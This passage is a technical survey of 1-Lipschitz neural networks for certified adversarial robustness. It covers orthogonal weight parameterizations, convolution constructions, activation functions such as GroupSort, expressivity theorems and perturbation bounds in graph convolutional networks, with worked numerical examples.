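Each singular value σ becomes σ(1 + β(1 − σ²)), so values above 1 shrink and values below 1 grow. When β is small, so is the change. With β = 0.01, a singular value of 1.2 falls only to 1.195, and the next gradient step may raise it again. The update doesn't guarantee a norm of at most 1, so a certificate would have to use the measured norms.

In return, the method needs little computation. For wide fully connected layers, Cisse and colleagues reduce it further by correcting only a random subset of the rows each time. They also replace the sum in each residual connection with a weighted average with learned weights, so these connections do not raise the bound.

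Penalties are still used alongside stricter methods. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe BRONet, which uses orthogonal layers in its main part but only penalizes the norm in its earliest layers. They found that this looser control of the early layers helped training.

### Formulas that produce a constrained matrix

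When a formula enforces the constraint, training adjusts a matrix θ of free parameters, and the layer multiplies its input by a matrix W computed from θ. Any θ gives a permitted W, so an ordinary optimizer works unchanged. However, every training step must evaluate the formula for every layer and compute gradients through it. After training, a fully connected layer can store W and run as fast as an unconstrained one.

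In the table, K stands for θ − θᵀ, and D is a diagonal matrix whose *i*-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row *i* of θᵀθ.

| Construction | Formula | Is the norm at most 1? | Main cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | θ / ‖θ‖ | Up to the error in the estimated norm | A few products of a matrix and a vector |
| Björck iteration | Repeat W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)) | Yes, from a suitable start | Several matrix products per step |
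| Matrix exponential | I + K + K²/2 + K³/6 + … | Up to the error from cutting off the series | One matrix product per term |
| Cayley transform | (I − K)(I + K)⁻¹ | Yes | A matrix inverse |
| AOL | θD^(−1/2) | Yes | One matrix product |
| SLL (a whole layer) | x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b) | Yes | One matrix product |
| Block reflector | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | Yes | The inverse of a smaller matrix |

#### Spectral normalization and fading signals

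Spectral normalization divides a matrix by its largest singular value. Dividing A by 2 gives the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), with singular values 1 and 0.6. Power iteration estimates the largest singular value from below, so the normalized matrix can have a norm slightly above 1. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) avoids this estimate with the formula γθ(αI + θᵀθ)^(−1/2), where α and γ are positive numbers. The formula turns each singular value σ of θ into γσ/√(α + σ²), which is always below γ. With α = γ = 1, the singular values of A become 0.89 and 0.77.

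Both methods leave some singular values below 1, and the losses build up with depth. If ten layers in a row use the normalized A, a signal along (1, −1) shrinks to 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6% of its original size. Later layers in an ordinary network could amplify the signal again, but no layer in a 1-Lipschitz network may amplify anything, so the loss is permanent.

Gradients fade in the same way. Training passes them backwards through the layers, multiplying by Wᵀ at each one, and Wᵀ has the same singular values as W. The early layers therefore receive almost no information about some directions. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a key obstacle to building such networks. The remedy is gradient norm preservation, where each layer passes gradients backwards without shrinking them. For a square weight matrix,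 this requires every singular value to be 1. *LipSSD* (2026), which applies Lipschitz bounds to object detection, uses nearly orthogonal layers instead of spectral normalization for this reason.

#### One step of Björck iteration

Björck iteration raises the smaller singular values to 1 as well. Starting from the normalized A, the first step goes as follows:

- WᵀW has rows (0.68, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.68).
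- I + ½(I − WᵀW) has rows (1.16, −0.16) and (−0.16, 1.16).
- Multiplying W by this matrix gives the rows (0.896, 0.104) and (0.104, 0.896).

The singular values are now 1 and 0.792. Each step turns σ into σ(3 − σ²)/2, so the smaller value then rises to 0.940, 0.995 and 0.99996. The matrix approaches the identity, which is the orthogonal matrix closest to A. Brau and colleagues point out that this step matches the Parseval correction with β = ½.

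For every σ from 0 to 2, σ(3 − σ²)/2 stays between −1 and 1. A single step therefore brings the norm down to at most 1, apart from rounding, even if power iteration slightly underestimated the norm beforehand. Stopping early weakens the gradients but does not invalidate the certificate.

Very small singular values take longer because each step multiplies them by only about 1.5. A value of 0.01 needs 13 steps to reach 0.98, and a value of zero stays at zero. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) say 12 to 25 steps are enough in practice in *Orthogonium*, a software library of orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers. Matrices with large singular values must be normalized first, since a singular value of 3 would grow to 9 in one step.

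The repeated matrix products take a lot of computing time, even on graphics processors. Experiments in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) showed that using only a few steps per update for most of training, and more towards the end, does not reduce classification performance.

#### The exponential and the Cayley transform

The matrix K = θ − θᵀ is skew-symmetric, meaning its transpose is −K. The transpose of exp(K) is therefore exp(−K), which is also the inverse of exp(K), so exp(K) is orthogonal. For example, if K has rows (0, −t) and (t, 0), exp(K) is a rotation by the angle t.

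A computer can only sum finitely many terms of the series. Stopping after K²/2 gives a matrix that stretches every vector by a factor of √(1 + t⁴/4). This factor is about 1.0000001 for t = 0.03, but 1.118 for t = 1, which is too large for a certificate. Three terms are therefore enough when K is small, but a larger K needs more.

The Cayley transform uses a matrix inverse rather than a truncated series, which can slow training when the matrices are large. For t = 0.5 it gives the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which are perpendicular and have length 1. Luo and colleagues note that it cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1. This rules out reflections and, in two dimensions, the half-turn. The exponential can produce the half-turn but not reflections.

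#### Almost-orthogonal and residual layers

Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) need neither iteration nor inverses, but they don't guarantee exact orthogonality. They rescale each column of θ separately. This turns diag(2, 0.5) into the identity, whereas spectral normalization turns it into diag(1, 0.25). AOL produces an orthogonal matrix if the columns of a square θ are already perpendicular. The columns of A are not, and for A, θᵀθ has rows (2.72, 1.28) and (1.28, 2.72). Both rows add up to 4, so AOL divides both columns by √4 = 2, which gives the same result as spectral normalization.

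The bound holds because each diagonal entry of D − θᵀθ equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues, so ‖θy‖² is at most yᵀDy for every vector y. Setting y = D^(−1/2)x gives ‖θD^(−1/2)x‖ ≤ ‖x‖.

The SLL layer uses the same D to build a residual connection with constant 1, where the general rule for x + f(x) gives 2. Suppose the input changes by v. Let u = θᵀv be the change before the ReLU and s the change after it. Then

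‖v − 2θD⁻¹s‖² ≤ ‖v‖² − 4 Σ sᵢ(uᵢ − sᵢ)/Dᵢ,

where Dᵢ is the *i*-th diagonal entry of D. The terms sᵢ(uᵢ − sᵢ) are never negative, which is the inequality for ReLU on which LipSDP is based. The output change is therefore never longer than v. With a single input, θ = 1 and no bias, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x), which equals −|x| and has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The full version also contains learned positive numbers q, which weight the entries of θᵀθ in the sums by qⱼ/qᵢ.

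Hu and colleagues report that AOL and SLL layers may start out far from orthogonal but become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

#### Signal decay before training starts

A network first has to get through the early stage of training, and in deep AOL networks the signal may already be lost there. Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications*, analysed plain feedforward ReLU networks that start from independent random weights and rescale them with the matrix D. They followed the variance of the signal, a measure of how widely its values spread, from one layer to the next:

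Var(yₗ) = (n/2) · Var(w) · Var(yₗ₋₁) + Var(b).

Here yₗ is an output of layer *l* before the ReLU, n is the number of inputs to the layer, w is an entry of the rescaled matrix, and b is a bias. Developers normally choose the spread of the initial weights so that (n/2) · Var(w) is 1. With AOL, changing the spread has no effect, because multiplying all the weights by ten also multiplies the divisor by ten and leaves the rescaled matrix the same.

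In layers with as many outputs as inputs, the factor (n/2) · Var(w) is at most ½, and it is much smaller in wide layers. With 2,048 inputs and outputs, the formula of Juston and colleagues gives about 1/74, so three such layers reduce the variance to less than three millionths of its original value. ReLU alone would halve the variance even after an orthogonal matrix. The rest of the reduction comes from D, which adds up thousands of small overlaps between random columns as if they could all reinforce one another. Starting from an orthogonal θ would avoid this further reduction, since AOL leaves an orthogonal matrix unchanged.

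Random biases can restore the variance in the forward pass, but the output of a deep network then reflects the biases and hardly depends on the input. The gradients still shrink just as fast in the backward pass. The analysis does not cover the residual SLL layer, which also passes x along directly and may behave differently.

### Why convolutions are harder

For an image of 32 × 32 pixels with 64 channels (numbers per pixel), a convolution written out as a matrix has about 4.3 billion entries, although the kernel, the small matrix that acts on each 3 × 3 patch, has only 36,864 free numbers. The certificate uses the spectral norm of the large matrix, and making the kernel orthogonal does not make that matrix orthogonal.

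For example, a convolution with the kernel (0.6, 0.8) computes each output as 0.6 times one number in a row plus 0.8 times its neighbour. The kernel has length 1 as a vector, but the convolution turns a constant signal of ones into a signal of 1.4s and shrinks an alternating signal of 1 and −1 to a fifth of its size.

The simplest fix is to reshape the kernel into a matrix, orthogonalize it, and divide it by a constant that accounts for the overlaps between positions. Parseval networks and most layers in LipSSD do this. In the example, the constant is √2 and the two factors become 0.99 and 0.14, so the bound is valid but some signals still shrink substantially.

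#### Building the kernel from small orthogonal pieces

Li and colleagues introduced BCOP (Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterization), which builds a large kernel from simple orthogonal convolutions. Some of these split the channel values at each pixel into two perpendicular parts, leave one in place and move the other to the neighbouring pixel, which preserves the input's Euclidean norm. A sequence of these convolutions and ordinary orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal and can be merged into a single kernel.

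The space of these convolutions consists of disconnected regions. For example, the number of dimensions that move to the neighbouring pixel is a whole number, so gradient descent cannot change it gradually. Li and colleagues proved that doubling the number of channels solves this, because one connected region of the larger space contains all BCOP convolutions of the original size. *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021) lists these drawbacks: doubling the channels takes four times as many parameters, a k × k kernel needs 2k − 1 matrices that must stay orthogonal throughout training, and BCOP reaches only some of the possible orthogonal convolutions.

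Skew Orthogonal Convolution (SOC) instead uses the matrix exponential, replacing matrix powers with repeated convolutions. In its original form, it has to apply the kernel several times to every input, even after training.

BCOP also could not skip pixels, which many image networks do to shrink the image between layers. Boissin and colleagues combine BCOP with a reshaped kernel to allow skipping while keeping the convolution orthogonal. Training on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, takes at most 13% longer with their layer than with ordinary convolutions. They also compute the SOC exponential once per update instead of once per input.

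#### Frequency-domain methods and block reflectors

A Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution acts on each frequency separately, multiplying the channel values by a small matrix. With suitable scaling, the transform preserves length, so the convolution is orthogonal whenever all the small matrices are. In the one-channel example, each small matrix is a single number. This number is 1.4 for the constant signal and has absolute value 0.2 for the alternating one, and the method rescales each to absolute value 1.

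Any formula for an orthogonal matrix can then work on convolutions, but it has to be computed separately at about half of the s² frequencies of an s × s image (symmetry gives the rest). The layer also has to compute a Fourier transform and its inverse for every input, and the arithmetic uses complex numbers.

Lai and colleagues reduce the work of building orthogonal matrices by using block reflectors. The formula I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ reverses the part of a vector that lies in the directions spanned by the columns of V and leaves the rest unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 2), the result has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal. V must have fewer columns than rows, because a square invertible V always gives −I. They typically use between an eighth and a half as many columns as rows, which by their count reduces the work in about the same proportion, compared with the Cayley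 transform.

The block reflector formula also needs no iteration. An earlier frequency-domain layer, LOT, approximates a matrix square root iteratively, and Lai and colleagues found that it could lose orthogonality with a standard random initialization. The disadvantage of block reflectors is that one layer can only reflect, so a quarter-turn, for instance, takes two reflections in a row.

Wrapping around the edges would mix the left side of an image with the right, so Lai and colleagues add a border of zeros before the transform and usually remove it afterwards. Removing the border loses a little of the signal, but it cannot increase the distance between two signals, so the certificate stays valid.

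### An optimizer that stays among orthogonal matrices

Manifold optimization removes the formula from the network. The layer's weights are themselves an orthogonal matrix, and the optimizer changes them only by rotation.

Suppose W is the identity, the gradient G has rows (0.3, 0.5) and (−0.1, 0.2), and the step size is 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent would give the rows (0.97, −0.05) and (0.01, 0.98), which are no longer orthogonal. The gradient is the sum of a symmetric part, with rows (0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2), and a skew-symmetric part, with rows (0, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0). To first order, the symmetric part stretches or shrinks vectors and the skew-symmetric part rotates them. The optimizer drops the symmetric part and takes the exponential of −0.1 times the skew-symmetric part, which is a rotation by 0.03 radians. For a general W, it splits WᵀG in the same way and multiplies W by the resulting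 rotation.

SOC has to exponentiate the whole parameter matrix, while LipNeXt exponentiates only the latest update, which is small enough that it can usually stop after a few terms of the series. For the rotation above, it would stop after K²/2, with an error of about one part in ten million. These errors build up over many thousands of updates, so at the end of each pass through the data the optimizer replaces every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

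Hu and colleagues also adapted Lookahead, a technique that moves the weights halfway back to an earlier position at regular intervals. Averaging two orthogonal matrices would break the constraint (for example, the average of the identity and a quarter-turn has a norm of 0.71), so they average the recent rotations instead.

#### Shifts in place of convolutions

Brau and colleagues know of no update of this kind that works directly on convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues justify leaving them out with a theorem about convolutions that have one channel, move one pixel at a time and wrap around at the edges. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. For example, for a kernel (a, b), preserving the length of a signal with one nonzero value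 requires a² + b² = 1, and preserving the length of a constant signal requires (a + b)² = 1. Subtracting gives 2ab = 0, so one entry is zero.

LipNeXt therefore moves information between pixels by shifting alone. Each block multiplies the channel values at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix R, then shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of four directions. The block then multiplies the result by Rᵀ and by another orthogonal matrix M, adds a bias and applies a 1-Lipschitz activation function. R determines which combinations of channels move, and would cancel with Rᵀ if there were no shift. One block moves information only to neighbouring pixels, but a stack of blocks moves it further. Each block also adds a learned number for every position to its input, which gives the network information about where in the image a value came from.

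This design uses no Fourier transforms or complex numbers, and it trains stably with low-precision arithmetic. On eight Nvidia H100 chips, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes for a pass through ImageNet, while a BRONet with 86 million parameters took 10.5 minutes.

### Whether the code keeps the bound

A proof that a layer is 1-Lipschitz applies only if the software computes what the proof describes. Boissin and colleagues tested the layers in Orthogonium by computing their singular values directly on small images and with faster methods on larger ones. For activation functions, they measured the largest stretch at sampled inputs.

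They found that the published HouseHolder activation lacked a factor of 1/√2, so its Lipschitz constant was √2 instead of 1. Ten such activations in a row would raise the product bound from 1 to 32, and a certificate computed with a constant of 1 would give a radius 32 times larger than the bound supports. They also noted that the proofs for SOC assume images that wrap around at the edges, while its code pads them with zeros. They consider it hard to determine how much this changes the layer's constant.

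## Activation functions and what a 1-Lipschitz network can represent

Even with orthogonal weights, a network can lose signal in its activation functions. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it maps all negative inputs to 0, which removes any difference between them. It also shrinks gradients, because backpropagation multiplies the gradient at each unit by the slope of the activation function, and ReLU's slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Preserving the gradient norm therefore requires a suitable activation function as well as suitable weights.

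### Half the slope of the absolute value

The absolute value function |x| has slope −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x, so it satisfies the 1-Lipschitz constraint. Suppose a network's first layer multiplies x by the column (1, −1)/√2, which has length 1. For x = 3 this gives the pair (2.12, −2.12). ReLU turns the pair into (2.12, 0), and a last layer with weights (1, 1)/√2 outputs 1.5. For x = −3, the pair is (−2.12, 2.12) and the output is also 1.5. The network therefore computes |x|/2, which has only half the permitted slope. Doubling the last layer's weights would correct the output but raise the product bound to 2.

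Other weights do not help in a network this shallow. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) proves that in a network with one input, one hidden layer and constrained weights, the total change in the output's slope can be no larger than that of the activation function. ReLU's slope changes by 1, from 0 to 1, while that of |x| changes by 2.

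### Why full slope forces a linear function

Extra layers do not remove the problem either. In *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse proved a theorem about networks of any depth with a single output. It has three conditions:

- Every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1.
- The activation function is 1-Lipschitz, acts on each entry separately, and is monotonic, so it never switches between rising and falling.
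- The gradient of the output with respect to the input has length 1 almost everywhere, which allows exceptions at isolated kinks.

Under these conditions, the network computes a linear function, possibly plus a constant. No such network can compute |x|, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero but is not linear.

The proof starts at the last layer. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product wDJ. Here w is the last layer's row of weights, D is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes dᵢ of the activation function at each unit, and J contains the slopes of everything before it. Neither wD nor J can have a norm above 1, so if the product has length 1, both norms must be exactly 1. The length of w is at most 1 as well, and multiplying by D cannot increase it, so w also has length 1. Therefore

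‖w‖² − ‖wD‖² = Σ wᵢ²(1 − dᵢ²) = 0.

No term in this sum is negative, so every term is zero. Every unit with a nonzero weight must have a slope of 1 or −1, and a monotonic activation function cannot switch between the two. The activation function therefore only adds a constant to these units and perhaps flips their sign, so the last two layers merge into a single linear layer. Repeating the argument reduces the whole network to one linear layer.

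The theorem concerns functions with full slope almost everywhere, which is a strong condition. Neumayer and colleagues extended it to functions that are less steep in places. With ReLU and constrained weights, the output has at most one linear piece with full slope. This excludes |x| and the hat function, which rises to a peak and falls again. Their result holds in every p-norm except the 1-norm.

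This also limits certificates. A single score gives the true distance to the decision boundary everywhere only if its slope is 1 almost everywhere, and under the theorem's conditions such a score is linear, so its boundary is flat. A constrained ReLU network can still have a curved boundary, but then some of its certified radii must be smaller than the true distances.

### Sorting instead of cutting off

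Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin or MinMax, depending on whether the larger or smaller number in each pair comes first.

In the example above, sorting turns both (2.12, −2.12) and (−2.12, 2.12) into (2.12, −2.12). A last layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 then outputs 3 in both cases. The network computes |x| exactly, and the weights of each layer have norm 1.

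Sorting reorders a vector's entries, so the vector keeps its length. Near any input without ties, sorting acts as a fixed permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. This matrix is orthogonal, so gradients keep their length too. Sorting can shrink the distance between two inputs. For example, (3, 1) and (1, 3) are 2.83 apart, but sorting makes them equal. It can never increase the distance, because the squared distance between a and b is ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b. Sorting leaves both lengths unchanged and cannot reduce a·b, which is largest when both vectors are in the same order.

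MaxMin folds the plane like a sheet of paper along the line where the two entries are equal. Multiplying by the orthogonal matrix with rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, taking the absolute value of the second entry, and multiplying by the matrix again gives the same fold. The theorem does not apply to the absolute value, which is not monotonic, or to MaxMin, which does not act on each entry separately. The HouseHolder activation generalizes MaxMin to folds along other lines, while ERNN uses the Weibull activation instead.

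Switching from ReLU to MaxMin does not rule out any functions, because MaxMin applied to the pair (x, 0) gives ReLU(x) as its larger output. Sorting groups larger than pairs also adds no new functions, since repeated comparisons of pairs can sort a list of any length. Larger groups can reduce the number of layers needed, but Anil and colleagues found that sorting a whole layer at once, which they call FullSort, often made training harder.

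They also proved that requiring orthogonal weights doesn't limit which functions a network can represent if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. Every weight matrix in such a network can be replaced by one whose singular values are all 1, without changing the function.

### Approximating every 1-Lipschitz function

A class of networks is a universal approximator of 1-Lipschitz functions if it contains a network as close as desired to any such function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. The usual proofs for neural networks do not help here, because they use weights that can make the Lipschitz constant very large. Anil and colleagues instead adapted the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about approximating continuous functions. Their restricted version requires two properties of a collection of 1-Lipschitz functions:

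- For any two points, and any two values that are no further apart than the points, some function in the collection takes those values there.
- For any two functions in the collection, it also contains their maximum and their minimum, computed separately at each point.

To see why this is enough, let f be the target, ε the permitted error and x a fixed point. For every other point y, some function in the collection agrees with f at both x and y, and it stays above f − ε in a small region around y. Finitely many of these regions cover the whole set, so the maximum of the corresponding functions is above f − ε everywhere and equals f at x. Each x gives such a maximum, and the minimum of finitely many of them, suitably chosen, stays above f − ε and is also below f + ε everywhere.

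A single linear layer can fit any two permitted values. Placing two networks side by side and sorting their outputs gives their maximum and minimum. Both networks read the same input, so the new first layer stacks their first weight matrices. Stacking two matrices with 2-norm 1 can produce a matrix with 2-norm √2, as with concatenation. If both matrices have ∞-norm 1, the stacked matrix does too, because the ∞-norm is the largest absolute row sum and stacking does not increase it.

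The theorem for GroupSort therefore limits all weight matrices after the first in the ∞-norm. It limits the first matrix in a mixed norm, which measures the input in a chosen p-norm and the output in the ∞-norm. If the input norm is the 2-norm, the mixed norm is the length of the matrix's longest row, and the theorem covers every single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the 2-norm. However, Neumayer and colleagues point out that ∞-norm constraints are rare in practice. The experiments in *Sandwich Slice* (2026), for example, use GroupSort with spectral normalization, which the theorem does not cover.

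#### A function that MaxMin cannot compute

Anil and colleagues left open whether GroupSort networks with 2-norm constraints are universal, and found no counterexample in their experiments. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, proved that these networks cannot represent every piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function exactly. Their example equals x + 1 for x ≤ −½, −x for −½ ≤ x ≤ ½, and x − 1 for x ≥ ½, so its graph looks like a slanted N.

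The average slope of this function approaches 1 over long distances. For example, it rises from −99 at x = −100 to 99 at x = 100, an average slope of 0.99. A MaxMin network must fold its signal at least once to produce the kinks. Suppose the first fold acts on a part of the signal with slope θ. Two inputs at equal distances on either side of the fold, δ apart, then become equal in that part, so the distance between their signals is at most δ√(1 − θ²). No later layer can increase this distance, so the average slope between the two inputs is at most √(1 − θ²), a fixed number below 1, however far apart they are.

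This argument relies on arbitrarily distant inputs, whereas universal approximation concerns bounded sets and allows a small error, so it does not settle the question Anil and colleagues left open. On the interval from −3 to 3, for example, the N-shaped function has an average slope of only 2/3, which leaves room for folding. Prach and Lampert trained small networks on this interval, and the MaxMin networks still failed to fit the function. The networks had only three layers of width 40 and used AOL weights, so the result may not hold for larger networks or other constraints.

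An activation function with three linear pieces can avoid the problem. Neumayer and colleagues proved that networks with such activations can approximate anything that networks with any other 1-Lipschitz activation acting on each entry separately can. With 2-norm constraints, they can also do everything that GroupSort networks can. Prach and Lampert made the N-shape into an activation function with two adjustable kinks, and proved that it can represent every piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function of one variable. Whether networks with three-piece activations are universal for several inputs is also unproved.

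### Residual networks with ReLU

ReLU can do much more in a network with residual connections. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied blocks of the form

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b),

where W has a spectral norm of at most 1 and τ lies between 0 and 2. Each block is 1-Lipschitz, for much the same reason as the SLL layer. They proved that networks made from such blocks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

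This does not contradict the theorem about monotonic activation functions, because the block can perform a sort. With W = (−1, 1)/√2, τ = 2 and no bias, the block is exactly MaxMin, which outputs the larger of its two inputs first. For the input (1, 4), Wx is 3/√2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Multiplying by 2Wᵀ gives (−3, 3), and subtracting this from the input gives (4, 1). For the input (4, 1), Wx is negative, so ReLU outputs zero and the input passes through unchanged.

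The theorem does not apply to this block because it covers only plain sequences of constrained matrices and activation functions. Written as such a sequence, the block would need one matrix that copies the input and computes Wx, and another that adds the copy to −2Wᵀ times the ReLU output. These matrices have norms √2 and √5, which exceed the limit of 1, although the whole block is 1-Lipschitz.

The universality proof does not limit the norm of the network's first matrix, which maps the input into a larger hidden space. It only requires the network as a whole to be 1-Lipschitz. In practice, however, developers usually limit this matrix to norm 1, and Murari and colleagues say their theory does not show that the resulting networks are universal.

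They therefore designed a second network with explicit limits on all its weights. For d inputs it needs only d + 3 hidden values per layer. A copy of the input takes up d of them, so the network can compute the linear pieces of a function one at a time. The other three hold intermediate results while the network takes maxima and minima of these pieces. The linear maps between the sorting steps may have a norm above 1, for example because they copy the same number into several places. But the constraints ensure that each of the three intermediate results, and the other d values taken together, are 1-Lipschitz functions of the original input. The output is a weighted sum whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz even though some of its layers are not.

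#### The limit comes from the bound

Neumayer and colleagues point out that ReLU networks whose true Lipschitz constant is at most 1 can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function. It is difficult to guarantee that constant with a bound that is easy to compute. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x| and has a true constant of 1, but its two weight matrices each have norm √2, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of 2.

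Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, reduce this slack with a different product. Two ReLUs whose inputs are always exact opposites can never both be on, so the method leaves out combinations in which both are on. For a tent-shaped function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the ordinary product bound is 2 for one copy and 2ᵐ for m copies in a row, while theirs is 1 in both cases. They prove that plain ReLU networks can approximate sufficiently smooth functions to any accuracy as depth grows while this bound stays fixed, though not necessarily at 1.

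### What training finds

A universality theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist in a large enough network, but not that training will find them. Anil and colleagues tested this with a task whose best solution is a cone with slope 1, scored so that the best possible result is 1. With 128 inputs and three layers, ReLU networks reached 0.51, MaxMin networks 0.87 and FullSort networks 1.00. With 512 inputs, the figures were 0.46, 0.72 and 1.00. Going from three layers to seven raised the MaxMin result for 512 inputs to 0.88, but the ReLU result only to 0.49. MaxMin and FullSort can represent the same functions if depth is unlimited, so part of the gap between them is due to the number of layers. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) notes that nobody had proved universality for 1-Lipschitz networks with a fixed number of layers.

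Another experiment separated the effect of the activation function from that of the weights. Anil and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks to maximise the difference between their average scores on real and generated images. The largest difference any 1-Lipschitz function can achieve is the Wasserstein distance, so a higher result means the network makes better use of its permitted slope.

| Activation | Weight constraint | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
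|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Spectral normalization | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| MaxMin | Spectral normalization | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| ReLU | Björck iteration | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| MaxMin | Björck iteration | 2.16 | 2.08 |

Each change helped by itself, but the networks with both did best by a wide margin.

ReLU networks can recover some slope if their units stay on. Anil and colleagues trained digit classifiers with the Lipschitz constant capped at 10. The ReLU network reached a slope of only about 8 on the training data, while the GroupSort network came much closer to 10. Under the tightest constraints, about 10% of the ReLU units stayed on across all training images. These units act linearly on this data, so the network loses some of its ability to represent complicated functions.

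A network that can represent more functions is not always a better classifier. When Prach and Lampert replaced MaxMin with their N-shaped activation in nine image-classification settings, certified accuracy at a radius of about 0.14 changed by between −0.6 and +0.9 percentage points. The starting values of the kinks mattered far more in one of these settings, AOL layers on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy there was 60.7% when the activation started out equivalent to MaxMin, but 51.2% when it started out as the identity, even though both networks could represent the same functions. Other limits on these networks therefore seem to affect accuracy more than the choice between these two activations.

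### Several outputs

The universality results for the 2-norm apply to networks with one output, which is enough to separate two classes. With ten classes, the standard certificate requires the whole vector of ten scores to be 1-Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues call universality for such vector outputs an open question. Anil and colleagues proved it for the ∞-norm, where a vector function is 1-Lipschitz whenever each of its entries is.

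Approximating each score with a separate 1-Lipschitz network does not guarantee that the score vector is 1-Lipschitz in the 2-norm. If all ten scores change by as much as the input, the vector changes by √10, or about 3.16, times as much. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026), which uses GroupSort networks to solve differential equations, gives the same square-root bound for networks built one output at a time. Murari and colleagues proved that their residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz vector function as closely as desired, but the approximating networks may have Lipschitz constants above 1.

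Separate networks can still provide a useful certificate. If each score is 1-Lipschitz, the gap between any two scores shrinks by at most twice the size of the perturbation, so the certified radius is half the margin, however many classes there are. A margin of 0.7 gives a radius of 0.35, compared with 0.49 if the whole vector is 1-Lipschitz. The standard formula with the constant √10 would give only 0.16.

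## How a perturbation spreads within a graph and between linked graphs

If a network applies the same 1-Lipschitz function to every node separately, altering one node's features changes only that node's output. Graph neural networks also use message passing, in which each node combines the values of its neighbours. This step has its own Lipschitz constant, which constraints on the weights do not control. An attacker can change this step by adding or removing edges.

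### Changing features on a fixed graph

The standard design is the graph convolutional network (GCN). Each layer turns a table of features H, with one row per node, into a new table

φ(ÃHW).

The weight matrix W mixes the features within each row, the graph matrix Ã mixes the rows of neighbouring nodes, and φ is a 1-Lipschitz activation function such as ReLU. The size of a table is the length of the vector that lists all its entries. If the features change by ΔH and the graph stays the same, the layer's output changes by at most

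‖Ã‖ ‖W‖ ‖ΔH‖,

where the norms of Ã and W are spectral norms. Without the activation function, some change in the features always reaches this bound. Over L layers, the product bound contains ‖Ã‖ L times, so keeping every W at norm 1 isn't enough.

The simplest graph matrix is A + I, the adjacency matrix with ones on the diagonal. The ones act as self-loops, so each node adds its own features to the sum of its neighbours' features. For a star, in which a central node is joined to nine leaves, this matrix has norm 4. Suppose each node has one feature, and a perturbation changes the centre's feature by 0.3 and each leaf's by 0.1. After one layer, the change is 0.3 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.2 at the centre and 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 at each leaf, four times as large as before. If all the features are positive, ReLU doesn't change them, so three layers multiply the perturbation by 4³ = 64 even though every weight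 is 1. A certificate that ignored message passing would give a radius 64 times too large.

GCNs therefore normally use symmetric normalization, which divides the entry for nodes u and v by √((dᵤ + 1)(dᵥ + 1)), where the degree dᵤ is the number of edges at u. In the star, the entry between the centre and a leaf becomes 1/√20, or 0.22. The length of the perturbation above then shrinks slightly, from 0.424 to 0.421.

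The norm is never above 1 on any graph. For a vector x with one number per node,

xᵀx − xᵀÃx = Σ (xᵤ/√(dᵤ + 1) − xᵥ/√(dᵥ + 1))²,

where the sum runs over all edges. The right side is never negative, so no eigenvalue of Ã exceeds 1, and a similar sum with plus signs shows that none is below −1. Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2020), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring*, note that 1 is always an eigenvalue, so the norm is exactly 1.

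A change still spreads, but its Euclidean length across all nodes does not grow. In a line of three nodes, a change of 1 at one end becomes 0.5 at that end and 0.41 in the middle after one layer. After two layers, the changes are 0.42, 0.34 and 0.17 from that end to the other, with a length of 0.56.

#### The choice of norm

Symmetric normalization controls the 2-norm of the change across all nodes, but an analysis may instead bound the largest change at any single node. The table gives the norm of the star's graph matrix under both measures.

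| Message passing in the star | Whole table (2-norm) | Largest change at a node |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 4 | 10 |
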